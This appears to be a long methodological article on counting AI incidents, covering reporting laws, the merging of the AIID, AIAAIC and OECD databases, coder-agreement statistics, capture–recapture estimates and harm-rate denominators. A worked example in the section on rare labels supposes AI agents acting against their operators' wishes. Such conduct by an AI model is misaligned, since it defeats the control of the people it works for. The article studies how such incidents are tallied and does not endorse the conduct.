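CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a national framework with three types of report. The law would require companies to report certain incidents, and individuals and groups could report others voluntarily. Journalists, watchdogs and the public could also submit what they knew, as contributors to the AI Incident Database do now. CSET bases this partly on US healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It also recommends a standard set of facts for every report and an independent agency to investigate the causes of major incidents, as transport safety boards do.

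SB 53 comes closest to CSET's proposal because it requires developers to report incidents and also gives the public a way to report them. Even a good framework would not produce a single reliable count, because the number of mandatory reports depends on the legal threshold and how many companies are covered, the number of voluntary reports on how safe people feel about reporting, and the number of citizen reports on public attention. An analyst should keep the three counts separate and merge them only after matching reports of the same event.

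### Confidential reports and public counts

One argument for keeping incident reports confidential is that an engineer is more likely to describe a mistake frankly if the description will not appear in a newspaper or, as McGregor feared, in a lawsuit.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold details when the incident involves an agent. Investigators may need the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, or the browser history that led it to a malicious page. Ezell and colleagues observe that public databases usually lack this material because it is sensitive. It can contain a user's private information, and a full account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. They recommend deciding separately what goes into an incident report and what the developer keeps for investigators to request.

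California can share confidential incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Officials could therefore have a fairly good picture of critical incidents while outside researchers have only an annual summary.

A total that nobody outside government can check is weak evidence, even if the reports behind it are reliable. If the reports were public, researchers could check whether two filings concern the same event, whether an incident also appears in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and whether a rise came from one company's new monitoring software. Customers and victims could also find out whether a failure had happened before.

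To count incidents, an analyst needs the date, the place, the type of system, the kind and severity of harm, and an ID that links follow-up reports to the original. Regulators can publish these details without releasing transcripts or working exploits. American regulators already publish individual crash reports for self-driving cars. The main difficulty for frontier AI is that few companies file reports, so the date and type of system may be enough to identify the developer even with the name removed.

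When the EU's AI Office finds that a company it supervises has broken the rules, or accepts binding commitments from one, it must publish the decision and name the parties. These decisions will be useful for studying individual failures, but they will cover only the cases the Office pursues, and a company can have a serious incident without breaking any rule.

California's annual summary will be the first test of whether a confidential reporting system can produce a useful public figure. If it listed 4 incidents one year and 8 the next, readers would need to know how many developers had filed reports, how many of the incidents the public had reported, and whether incidents were counted in the year they happened or the year they were discovered. If they were counted by year of discovery, one developer that found four old incidents in an audit could double the count.

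## Merging and labelling records from several databases

The EU and US reporting laws have yet to produce a public total, so the fullest count available comes from combining the incident databases. Adding up their totals would count many events two or three times. Analysts have to decide which records describe the same event, then label each distinct event by kind of harm, victim or cause. They now use language models for much of this work.

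In November 2026, Simeon Allmendinger and three colleagues merged records from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor for *Whose Risks Count?* to get a single list of incidents to compare with companies' filings. They used AIID's records as of 1 September 2026 and the other two databases' records as of 8 September.

### Six steps from records to incidents

Their procedure has six steps:

1. They joined records that shared an AIID identifier or the web address of an article.
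2. A language model read the summary of every OECD event that no AIID or AIAAIC record covered. It kept the event only if harm had occurred and an AI system had played a part in it.
3. Software put records into the same cluster if their dates were within 45 days of each other and their titles and summaries used similar words.
4. The model divided each cluster into groups, one for each incident. To respect the human editors' decisions, it could not merge two AIID or AIAAIC records at this step.
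5. The model then compared pairs: similar records from AIID and AIAAIC, and groups that an earlier split might have separated by mistake. If it judged a pair to be the same incident, two more runs checked the pair without seeing the first answer, and the majority of the three decided.
6. Each incident took the identifier of its AIID or AIAAIC record or, if it had neither, of its earliest record.

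"Similar words" has an exact meaning here. The software gives each word in a record a weight (called TF-IDF) that is higher if the word is frequent in that record and rare in the others. "AI" has almost no weight because nearly every record contains it. If *a* and *b* are the weights of each word in two records, their similarity is

similarity = Σ*ab* / (√Σ*a*² × √Σ*b*²),

which runs from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. Step 3 requires at least 0.2, and step 5 requires at least 0.3 for two AIID or AIAAIC records.

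In the hypothetical pharmacy case, one record might have the title "Pharmacy AI error hospitalises patient" and another "Family sues pharmacy over AI dosing". Suppose the weights are 3 for "pharmacy", 2 for "error", 4 for "hospitalises" and 2 for "patient" in the first, and 3 for "family", 3 for "sues", 3 for "pharmacy" and 4 for "dosing" in the second. Only "pharmacy" appears in both, so the similarity is 3 × 3 / (√33 × √43) = 0.24. If at least one of the records came from the OECD monitor, this would put them in the same cluster, and the model could then identify the lawsuit as a result of the overdose. If one came from AIID and the other from AIAAIC, the similarity would be below the required 0.3, and they would probably remain two incidents unless they cited the same article.

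The model can only merge records that the software has brought together, so a weak filter leaves duplicates that no later step is likely to find. Filters based on shared words may be too weak. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested how well software could link a report to the right AIID incident, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. A standard word-matching method ranked the right incident in its top three 58% of the time. A small neural network that compares meanings, which they had trained on AIID data, did so 98% of the time, but only 77% when it was given just titles.

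A threshold of 0.2 is much easier to pass than a ranking against hundreds of other incidents, so the 58% is not an estimate of how many duplicates the merger caught. The 98% slightly overstates the network's performance, because every test report belonged to an incident already in the database and the network never had to recognise a new one. Still, Russo and colleagues ran their experiments on a single workstation, and a filter of this kind would be an easy improvement to step 3.

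The 45-day window is probably a bigger problem. AIID dates an incident by when it happened, whereas the OECD monitor uses the date of the news report. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date on the record, the record's date was a median of 117 days later, and at least 485 days later for a quarter of them. If AIID dates a death to February and the OECD monitor dates a story about the resulting lawsuit to August, the two records are too far apart to enter the same cluster. A shared article could still join them in step 1, but otherwise they would probably count as two incidents.

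### What the 9,001 incidents include

The merged list has 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and 6 September 2026. Of these, 2,872 come from AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. The monitor listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September, or around 10,800 incidents if incidents made up the same share as in spring. By that rough estimate, the merged list leaves out some 40% of the OECD's incidents because they failed the screening, duplicated one another or matched a record in the other databases.

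These totals do not show how much the databases overlap. When an OECD record matched one from AIID or AIAAIC, the incident was counted in the 2,872, so the 6,129 should be incidents that only the OECD monitor had. But the monitor could also have had a few hundred of the 2,872, or most of them, and the number in both AIID and AIAAIC is also unclear. To estimate from the overlap how many incidents all three databases missed, a researcher would have to go back to the individual records and check which databases each incident came from.

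The total is more likely to be too high than too low as a count of the distinct events in these databases. Allmendinger and colleagues told the model to keep records separate when it was unsure, reasoning that a missed merge only leaves a duplicate, while a wrong merge erases an incident. This is sensible for studying individual cases, since a reader can spot a duplicate but not a missing incident, but it biases the count upward by an unknown amount.

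Some of the 9,001 may not be individual harmful events. The screening in step 2 applied only to OECD events without a match, so AIID's near misses could still be in the list. The model also kept round-up articles separate from the events they described, and a round-up that reported actual harm would pass the screening. An article about ten suicides linked to chatbots could therefore count as an eleventh incident.

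### Entries, cases and harms

Mengesha and colleagues' search for chatbot self-harm cases shows how much this matters. They removed duplicates and composite stories from the OECD results for both 2024 and 2025, so readers can compare growth before and after cleaning. The individual AIID cases exclude composite stories and safety tests.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
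| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |

The databases disagree about growth before cleaning and agree exactly afterwards. This agreement deserves little weight, because one more suicide in the OECD monitor's 2024 count would have reduced its growth from 3 times to 1.5 times. Cleaning did remove most of the apparent tenfold rise in the OECD data, though, so the raw figures were badly misleading. Mengesha and colleagues report only the combined effect of removing duplicates and composite stories, so their figures don't show how much each contributed to the reduction.

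AIID has the opposite problem, because a few of its entries cover a huge number of harms. Its 12 matches for 2025 represent an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms, nearly all of which come from two composite entries. One is an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other is an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote various harms. The same search can therefore give a count of 12 entries, 6 individual cases or at least 10,000 harms.

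The OpenAI entry also means that the database counts and a separate estimate of harm share an input. Mengesha and colleagues note that the rise in their database counts is consistent in direction with their main estimate of harm, which they built from OpenAI's published share of users with suicidal planning or intent. But a large part of the rise in AIID's harms comes from an OpenAI statement on much the same subject, and quite possibly the same statement, so that part of the agreement is not independent evidence. The individual cases are independent evidence and should be reported on a separate line from harms that an analyst has inferred from composite stories.

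### Cases that editors cannot settle

Reading more carefully doesn't always show how many incidents an event involved. Paeth and colleagues, who drew on seven years of editing AIID, group these difficulties into four kinds: unclear timing, repeated failures, harm to society as a whole and facts that nobody can establish.

Allmendinger and colleagues' main example of unclear timing is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Nobody knows exactly when the authorities began using the algorithm, and it is hard to say when the harm to a family ended. AIID has one entry for the whole scandal, but one could argue that each family suffered a separate incident. Allmendinger and colleagues count a continuous episode as one incident, so the scandal counts once in their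 list. This rule makes their count easier to reproduce, but someone with a different rule could get a number thousands of times larger for the same events.

Influence campaigns raise a similar problem. AIID has an entry for a Russian deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, and another for Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine. It is debatable whether the deepfake is a separate incident or part of the campaign.

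Repeated failures are common because one system can harm many people in the same way. AIID lists some Tesla crashes individually, but it also has a single entry for a US investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents. The reporting on these is often too vague to tell the crashes apart. A chatbot or translation program can make the same mistake thousands of times. AIID's editors have proposed recording such cases as "variants" of a known incident if they involve the same causes and systems and similar harms. This would at least let an analyst count both the patterns and the occurrences.

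Harm to society may have no identifiable victim. According to one AIID entry, YouTube's recommendations showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US election. It isn't clear that this harmed any one viewer, so people would count the incident only if they believe that polarisation is itself a harm.

Finally, investigators cannot establish some facts. To show that an AI system caused a harm, they have to know what would have happened without the system. The developer may not know either, especially if a customer modified the system or nobody kept the logs, so Paeth and colleagues expect missing information even under mandatory reporting. Of the merged list's 3,828 incidents of malicious use, 1,706 have no named organisation that provided or deployed the AI. Only 4,276 of all 9,001 incidents have a start date for the harm. Annual totals for the rest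 partly reflect when journalists or editors wrote about them.

One of the two main labelling schemes on AIID's site, which covers the technical causes of failures, handles uncertain labels quite well. Annotators mark each label as known or potential and record the supporting text and their reasoning. An analyst can then report a range, from the number of known cases to the number of known and potential cases combined. The same approach would work for ambiguous episodes, with one total that counts each episode once and another that counts every separately documented victim.

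### How to measure agreement between coders

Once the incidents are in a list, annotators label them. CSET, which runs the other main labelling scheme on AIID's site, repeatedly revised its definitions and examples to help annotators agree. Paeth and colleagues report that these revisions reduced the variation in labels but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds. Researchers therefore measure how often annotators agree.

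The share of records on which two coders agree is a poor measure when one label is very common. If two people each called 95% of incidents "harmful" at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

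In *Whose Risks Count?*, two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, compared 94 incidents with passages from the filings of the companies involved. They judged whether the best passage for each incident described the kind of harm that had occurred.

| | Fable: match | Fable: mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus: match | 88 | 1 | 89 |
| Opus: mismatch | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 89 | 5 | 94 |

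The models agreed on 88 + 4 = 92 of the 94 incidents, so *p*ₒ = 0.979. By chance, both would choose "match" with probability 89/94 × 89/94 and "mismatch" with probability 5/94 × 5/94, so *p*ₑ = 0.899. Kappa is then (0.979 − 0.899) / (1 − 0.899) = 0.79. This is lower than the raw agreement of 98% because the models would be expected to agree on about 90% of incidents by chance.

Kappa is also unstable when one label is rare. If Fable had labelled just one of the four shared mismatches differently, agreement would have been 97% and kappa would have dropped to 0.65. A kappa from a small sample needs a margin of error, or at least the underlying table, so that readers can see how few records it depends on.

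The other common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike kappa, alpha can handle more than two coders and missing labels. It also pools the coders' labels to work out chance, whereas kappa uses each coder's own frequencies. For the table above, *D*ₒ is 2/94, or 0.021, *D*ₑ is 0.101, and alpha is also 0.79.

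### What each level of agreement permits

Researchers usually follow Klaus Krippendorff's convention that an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Allmendinger and colleagues instead use an older, more generous scale from 1977, on which anything above 0.60 is "substantial" agreement. A kappa of 0.66 is therefore "substantial" on the 1977 scale but too low to use under Krippendorff's limits. Krippendorff's limits are better for counts because errors in the labels directly affect the totals.

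The next table applies his limits to the two studies. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all 9,001 incidents in the merged list, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently labelled a tenth of them in three separate runs, so the kappas for that list are ranges. In the other study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two people labelled 1,331 child-related incidents, and the researchers measured agreement on a random 150.

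| Study | Label | Agreement | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged list | Risk type, such as fraud or privacy | κ 0.88–0.90 | Firm counts of the common types |
| Merged list | Who provided the AI system | κ 0.86–0.92 | Firm counts |
| Merged list | Who suffered the harm | κ 0.76–0.83 | Tentative counts |
| Merged list | Where the harm arose: in the system, in its use or in society | κ 0.73–0.80 | Tentative counts |
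| Merged list | Who deployed the AI system | κ 0.66–0.84 | Tentative at best, after checking by hand |
| Child-related incidents | Harm category | α 0.73 | Tentative counts |
| Child-related incidents | Failure mode | α 0.67 | Large differences only |
| Child-related incidents | Worst-case flag, where harm was unconfirmed | κ 0.58 | Finding cases to read |

The range for deployers is wide, given that the models had the same instructions and the same incidents each time. Researchers who ran the models only once could have got 0.84 without knowing that another run might give 0.66. Those who use language models as coders should report several runs, as Allmendinger and colleagues did.

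Low agreement between coders matters less when we know which labels they confused. Among the child-related incidents, the most common failure mode was "violation of contextual norms" (398 incidents), which covers AI systems that break expectations about safety or age in the settings where they are used. "Governance noncompliance" had 227. Coders agreed less on the boundary between these two than on most others, so the gap between 398 and 227 could partly reflect how they resolved doubtful cases. The combined figure of 625, or 47% of all the incidents, does not depend on that boundary. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* treats every result that relies on the failure modes as provisional, which is right for the separate categories but perhaps a little too cautious for the combined one.

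Labels with high agreement can still give an inaccurate count of a rare event. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 incidents involve an AI agent that acted against its operator's wishes. A coder identifies all 50 but also gives that label to 19 (2%) of the other 950. The kappa between this coder's labels and the truth is 0.83, which is in the "firm" range, but the coder's count is 69, which is 38% too high. Categories that bear on catastrophic risk tend to be rare, so somebody should read every incident in them, even when the overall kappa is high.

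### When two models make the same mistakes

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for shared errors. Suppose a yes-or-no label should be "yes" for half the records, and two coders each get 10% of the records wrong. If they err independently, they agree on 82% of the records and kappa is 0.64. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every record and kappa is 1. Each coder is 90% accurate in both cases, so coders who make the same errors look much more reliable than they are.

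This is a concern for the merged list because every model that worked on it came from one developer, Anthropic. Models from the same company probably have similar training data and methods, and here they also followed the same written instructions, so they could easily misread the same kinds of incident in the same way. The kappa of 0.90 between Opus and Sonnet therefore shows that the labels are consistent, but it is weaker evidence that they are correct. The repeated checks in step 5 of the merger have the same limitation, since three runs can correct a random error but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

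Allmendinger and colleagues required the model to support every label with an exact quotation from the record or its articles. This makes invented facts less likely, although a model can still misjudge a genuine quotation. They also compared Opus's labels with a human coder's on 100 incidents and found an overall kappa of 0.92, the most reassuring figure in the paper. But with 24 risk types, 100 incidents is only about four per type on average, so the overall kappa could hide poor performance on the rarer types. It also doesn't measure whether the model merged the right records.

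Mengesha and colleagues compared their own language model with a panel of people on two questions. The model disagreed with the panel no more than the panel's members disagreed with one another. The researchers call the comparison a sanity check because it had too few data points for a meaningful statistical test.

A stronger test of the merged list would be fairly easy, because the instructions are public and work with other models. Someone could run them on a model from a different developer and have people read the incidents on which the two models disagree. They should also read a random sample of the incidents on which the models agree, since any shared errors would be among those.

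## Estimating the incidents that no database recorded

All 9,001 incidents in the merged list were in at least one database. Capture–recapture estimates how many more incidents were in none, using the overlap between separate lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. To count fish, for example, they mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch have the mark. Other researchers have since applied the method to war deaths and modern slavery.

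Official records can also miss many incidents. According to *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports involving pregnancy, roughly two-thirds of road-crash injuries in Queensland had no matching police record. In France, national police counts rose to 3.4 times their original size after researchers corrected them with a registry.

### The estimate from two lists

Suppose that two databases cover the same kind of incident in the same year. One has 200 incidents, the other has 150, and 60 are in both. The second database therefore has 60 of the first one's 200, or 30%. If it also has 30% of all incidents, its 150 are 30% of the total, and the total is 500. With *A* and *B* for the sizes of the lists, *m* for the number in both and *N* for the total, *m*/*A* = *B*/*N*, so

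*N* = (*A* × *B*) / *m*.

Together the databases have 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents, which leaves 210 on neither list.

This formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when the overlap is zero. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman corrects most of this:

*N* = (*A* + 1)(*B* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

Chapman's estimate here is 201 × 151 / 61 − 1 = 497. Its variance is approximately (*A* + 1)(*B* + 1)(*A* − *m*)(*B* − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)), or 1,658. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 41, and the 95% confidence interval is about 417 to 576.

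With AI incidents the numbers are often much smaller. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual chatbot self-harm cases in AIID and three in the OECD monitor. The estimated total depends on how many of these were the same cases:

| Cases in both | Simple formula | Chapman's version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate | 27 |
| 1 | 18 | 13 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |

One match more or less can change the answer by half, so nobody should try to estimate the total from these nine records.

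### Four assumptions

The range of 417 to 576 accounts only for chance variation. It also depends on four assumptions: both lists cover the same fixed set of incidents (a closed population), the analyst has matched the records correctly, the lists are independent (an incident on one is no more or less likely to be on the other), and every incident has an equal chance of being on a given list. A 1995 review by Hook and Regal, cited in *Counting the Uncounted*, names independence and equal chances as the assumptions that fail most often, but all four are hard to meet with AI databases.

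A year's incidents are a closed population only if both databases could have included each of them, but the databases define incidents differently. If 50 of the 200 incidents on the first list were near misses that the second list excludes, the estimate should be 150 × 150 / 60 = 375, so the estimate of 500 would be a third too high.

Slow data entry matters less. If the first database had entered only a random half of its incidents, it would have 100 incidents and an overlap of 30, and the estimate would still be 500. But AIID's contributors probably submit the widely reported incidents first. The monitor is more likely to have those too, so an early estimate would be somewhat low.

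Missed matches raise the estimate because they shrink the overlap. If software fails to link 10 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate becomes 200 × 150 / 50 = 600. If it misses half of them, the estimate becomes 1,000. Duplicates within a list also raise the estimate. With 30 unnoticed duplicates that match nothing, the second list would have 180 records and the estimate would again be 600.

*Whose Risks Count?* probably missed some matches when it merged records, because it used a 45-day window and kept doubtful records separate. Capture–recapture magnifies such errors. Ten missed matches would add ten duplicates to a merged list of 290 incidents, but would add 100 nonexistent incidents to the estimate of 500.

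Copying has the opposite effect. Suppose that 20 of the 60 shared records were on the second list only because its editors copied them from the first. Without them, the second list would have 130 incidents and the overlap would be 40, so the estimate would be

200 × 130 / 40 = 650.

AI incident databases use one another's work. The first step of the merger joined records that shared an AIID identifier, which suggests that some entries in other databases cite AIID. The Agent Incident Registry includes existing incident databases among its sources. An analyst removing copied records would need to know which of them the second database's editors would have found anyway, because removing those too would make the estimate too high.

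The lists would not be independent even without copying, because AIAAIC, like AIID and the OECD monitor, draws mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights*. A story that ran in fifty newspapers has a good chance of reaching all three, while one that ran only in a local paper may reach none, so incidents also don't have equal chances of being listed.

The effect can be very large. In this invented example, there are 1,000 incidents, of which the press covers 200 widely and 800 hardly at all:

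| | Incidents | Chance of being on each list | First list | Second list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely reported | 200 | 80% | 160 | 160 | 128 |
| Barely reported | 800 | 5% | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | | 200 | 200 | 130 |

The estimate is 200 × 200 / 130 = 308, less than a third of the true total. Separate estimates for the two groups would be exactly right, at 160 × 160 / 128 = 200 and 40 × 40 / 2 = 800. Dividing incidents by language, country or kind of harm before estimating can therefore help a great deal. But the figure of 800 depends on just two shared records, and a third shared record would reduce it to 533.

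For AI incidents, the result could be too low or too high, so it isn't a safe minimum. Shared sources lower it, while missed matches, duplicates and differences in scope raise it, and nobody knows which errors are larger. They can also cancel out by chance. In the copying example, software that missed 14 of the 60 matches would give 200 × 150 / 46 = 652, which is almost exactly right.

### Migrant deaths in the Mediterranean

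Two lists give three counts: incidents on the first list only, on the second only, and on both. The simple formula uses all three, leaving none to check whether the lists are independent. Three lists give seven counts. A model with independent lists has four unknowns (the total and each list's coverage), which leaves three counts for estimating how strongly each pair of lists is related.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) shows how this works, using records from the Missing Migrants Project, which the International Organization for Migration (IOM) runs. Between February 2014 and December 2025, the project recorded 1,562 fatal incidents on the route, in which 25,712 people died or went missing.

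The project names its sources for each incident, and Zens and Sigman sorted these into four lists. The list of UN and other intergovernmental bodies had 72% of the recorded incidents, the media 30%, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 17%, and official bodies such as coast guards 11%. An incident with the sources "IOM Libya, Lana News" was on the UN and media lists. In a simpler version, they combined the UN and NGO lists, which left three:

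| Lists with the incident | Incidents |
|---|---|
| UN/NGO only | 977 |
| Official only | 35 |
| Media only | 236 |
| UN/NGO and official | 76 |
| UN/NGO and media | 170 |
| Official and media | 33 |
| All three | 35 |
| None | Unknown |

The simple formula gives very different totals depending on which two lists are used. The UN/NGO and media lists give 1,258 × 474 / 205 = 2,909 incidents, and the UN/NGO and official lists give 2,029. The official and media lists give 1,248, which is impossible because the project had already recorded 1,562. Newspapers probably use government press releases, so those two lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The 2,909 may be too high because the media list was the strongest in 2014 and 2015 and the UN/NGO list became the strongest later, so they overlap less over the whole period than they would in a typical year.

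All three lists together can allow for these relationships. If the relationship between any two lists is equally strong for incidents on and off the third, the number on none of them is the product of the counts for one list and for all three, divided by the product of the counts for two:

(977 × 35 × 236 × 35) / (76 × 170 × 33) = 662.

The total is then about 2,224. This is the simplest case of a log-linear model. It uses all seven counts, so none are left to test its assumption.

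Zens and Sigman's main model uses four lists and a different approach, called latent classes. It divides the incidents into hidden groups, which might correspond to small dinghies far from any rescue ship or to large boats whose sinking involves several agencies. The lists are independent within a group, but an incident's chance of being on each list depends on its group. If those chances were 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%, an incident would be on no list with probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 39%. Differences between the groups account for the relationships between the lists, as the difference between widely and barely reported incidents did above.

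The groups' shares can differ across the 24 half-year periods, since reporting in 2014 was very different from reporting in 2025. Each group has its own distribution of deaths, so the model can also estimate the deaths in unrecorded incidents. If the model is right, each interval below contains the true value with 95% probability.

| | Recorded | Middle estimate | 95% interval | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
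| Incidents | 1,562 | 2,482 | 2,170–2,952 | 53–72% |
| Deaths | 25,712 | 35,521 | 31,922–41,413 | 62–81% |

The unrecorded incidents tend to be smaller. An incident with few deaths had a slightly better than 60% chance of being on at least one list, and a larger one had about a 75% chance. By the middle estimates, the project missed 920 incidents with about 9,800 deaths, or 11 per incident, compared with 16.5 per recorded incident. Scaling up the deaths by the same factor as the incidents would give nearly 41,000, around 15% more than the model's estimate. AI incidents may well follow the same pattern, at least for sudden physical harm, so a correction for missing incidents should not be applied to the number of victims or to the largest disasters.

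### How far to trust the Mediterranean estimate

Zens and Sigman tested their model on simulated data, where they knew the true number of missed incidents. Across three settings with 200 datasets each, the model's 95% intervals contained the true number 95.5% of the time. A regression that treated the lists as independent worked well when the lists were independent, but it underestimated the number of missed incidents by 60% when some incidents were much easier to detect than others. AI databases are probably much closer to the second situation.

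Zens and Sigman also tried a quick formula by Anne Chao, which estimates the number of missed incidents as *f*₁² / (2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of incidents on exactly one list and *f*₂ the number on exactly two. Its estimates were about 67% too high in the simulations, even when the lists were independent. For the Mediterranean, it would give 1,139² / (2 × 364) = 1,782 missed incidents, well above the model's upper limit of 1,390.

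The results were fairly stable across 243 alternative sets of starting assumptions. Splitting the official list into European and other bodies changed them more, giving an interval of 34,060 to 45,075 deaths. That version relied on a few combinations of lists, and each combination had only one or two incidents.

A more serious limitation is that one team at the IOM compiled all four lists, so they are not really separate. If the team already had a UN report, it might not have noted a newspaper article about the same shipwreck. Zens and Sigman expect such gaps to make their estimate too low, although in the two-list formula a smaller overlap makes the estimate too high. With three lists, the direction depends on which sources are missing. If ten of the 33 incidents on the official and media lists had also had a UN report, the estimated number of missed incidents would rise from 662 to 1,222.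 If ten of the 977 incidents on the UN/NGO list alone had also been in the media, it would fall to 619.

Zens and Sigman can't use the model to test whether the lists are independent within each group, so they define their result narrowly, as the number of incidents that the Missing Migrants Project aims to record but missed.

### Harms that no list could include

Capture–recapture extrapolates from incidents that had some chance of being on a list. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 incidents in the earlier example, there were also 5,000 unfair loan refusals that nobody had traced to an AI system. None of these would be on either list, so *A*, *B* and *m* would stay the same, and so would the estimate. Adding more news-based lists would not help. Latent-class models can allow for a group with a low chance of being recorded, but if a group has no chance of being recorded, the data are the same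 as if it did not exist.

*Counting the Uncounted* uses a different method that needs only one source. It estimates the share of cases missed from an outside figure for how many to expect and a check of the records that its software did not flag. Someone could do the same for the OECD monitor by reading a random sample of the AI stories that its models discard each day. If 5 in every 1,000 described incidents, the monitor would be missing about five a day. This would estimate how many incidents in the news the software misses, but would not cover incidents that were never reported.

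### The missing estimate for AI incidents

Nobody seems to have published a capture–recapture estimate of AI incidents. Searches of the main computer science preprint server find none, though one could exist elsewhere. Mengesha and colleagues cite epidemiological work on the method but use the databases only as a lower bound on harm. They argue that under-reporting is so common that even a database with some overcounting is likely to give a reasonable minimum. That is plausible for most harms, but a minimum doesn't indicate how much higher the true number is.

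Published totals can't provide this estimate because they usually leave out how many incidents the databases share. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* counts 1,331 child-related incidents: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. These add up exactly to the total, so each incident has been assigned to a single database, even if others also recorded it.

The merged list has the same problem. If *m* of its 2,872 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC were also in the OECD monitor, which had another 6,129, the simple formula would give 2,872 × (6,129 + *m*) / *m*:

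| Overlap, if it were | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 500 | 38,077 |
| 1,000 | 20,474 |
| 2,000 | 11,673 |

None of these is a real estimate, since the overlap is invented and the lists share sources. But the total could more than triple depending on the actual overlap, which is unpublished. Allmendinger and his colleagues could probably tabulate it from the records they gathered for each incident.

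To turn this table into a credible estimate, the analyst would have to know how each database found each shared record, to separate copies from independent discoveries. People would have to check a sample of the matches and of the near-matches that the software rejected. The lists would also need a common unit, because Kumar and colleagues give a whole malware campaign one record however many victims it had, whereas another database might have an entry for each victim.

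Above all, at least one list should come from outside the news. A narrow category would be the easiest place to start. For example, when a lawyer submits a filing with citations that an AI system invented, the filing is in the court's records whether or not a journalist writes about it. A researcher could search a random sample of court records for such cases and check how many are in AIID.

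## Turning a count into a rate

Even a complete count of AI incidents gives a harm rate only when an analyst divides it by exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. The rate depends heavily on which opportunities the analyst counts.

### Three rates from the same harms

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers three measures of exposure for medical AI. The narrowest is the model output, meaning every prediction, risk score or warning, whether or not a clinician sees it. The second is the assisted decision, in which a clinician responds to the system's recommendation. The broadest is the patient encounter, which counts if an AI system was active in any capacity.

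Suppose a hospital has 10 harms in one year and 15 in the next. Between the two years, it installs software that continually recalculates patients' risk scores in the background, and its doctors begin to consult AI more often.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Model outputs | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | +300% |
| Assisted decisions | 50,000 | 75,000 | +50% |
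| Patient encounters with AI | 20,000 | 20,000 | None |
| Harms per million outputs | 10 | 3.75 | −62.5% |
| Harms per 10,000 decisions | 2 | 2 | None |
| Harms per 10,000 encounters | 5 | 7.5 | +50% |

The software's seller could report that the harm rate had fallen by more than half, a patients' group could report that it had risen by half, and both would be right. Harms per output fell mostly because of background calculations that nobody looked at. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that exposure is part of what an evaluation measures, not a correction to add afterwards. An analyst should therefore choose the measure of exposure before seeing the results.

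For most purposes the assisted decision seems the best of the three, because it is the point at which AI affects care. Hospitals could count these decisions, but Santoro notes that most electronic health records don't flag them. Encounters are easier to estimate, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one. One hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, and current records can't show which one contributed to a harm.

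None of these rates shows that AI caused the harms. If doctors working without AI had 3 harms per 10,000 decisions, the AI-assisted rate of 2 would look better, but doctors might have used AI only for easier cases. Santoro points out that establishing the cause would require a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

An average can also hide a group that fares much worse. If 15,000 of the 75,000 decisions concerned uninsured patients, and those patients suffered 9 of the 15 harms, their rate would be 6 per 10,000 decisions, compared with 1 for everyone else. This is why Santoro wants hospitals to break down exposure by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

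### When nobody records the exposure

In most fields, analysts have fewer denominators to choose from. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but employers do not have to disclose how many hiring decisions AI influenced. The share of companies using the software is a poor substitute because it can hardly rise above 99%. Any increase in discrimination cases would therefore look like a higher harm rate, even if each company had only screened more people.

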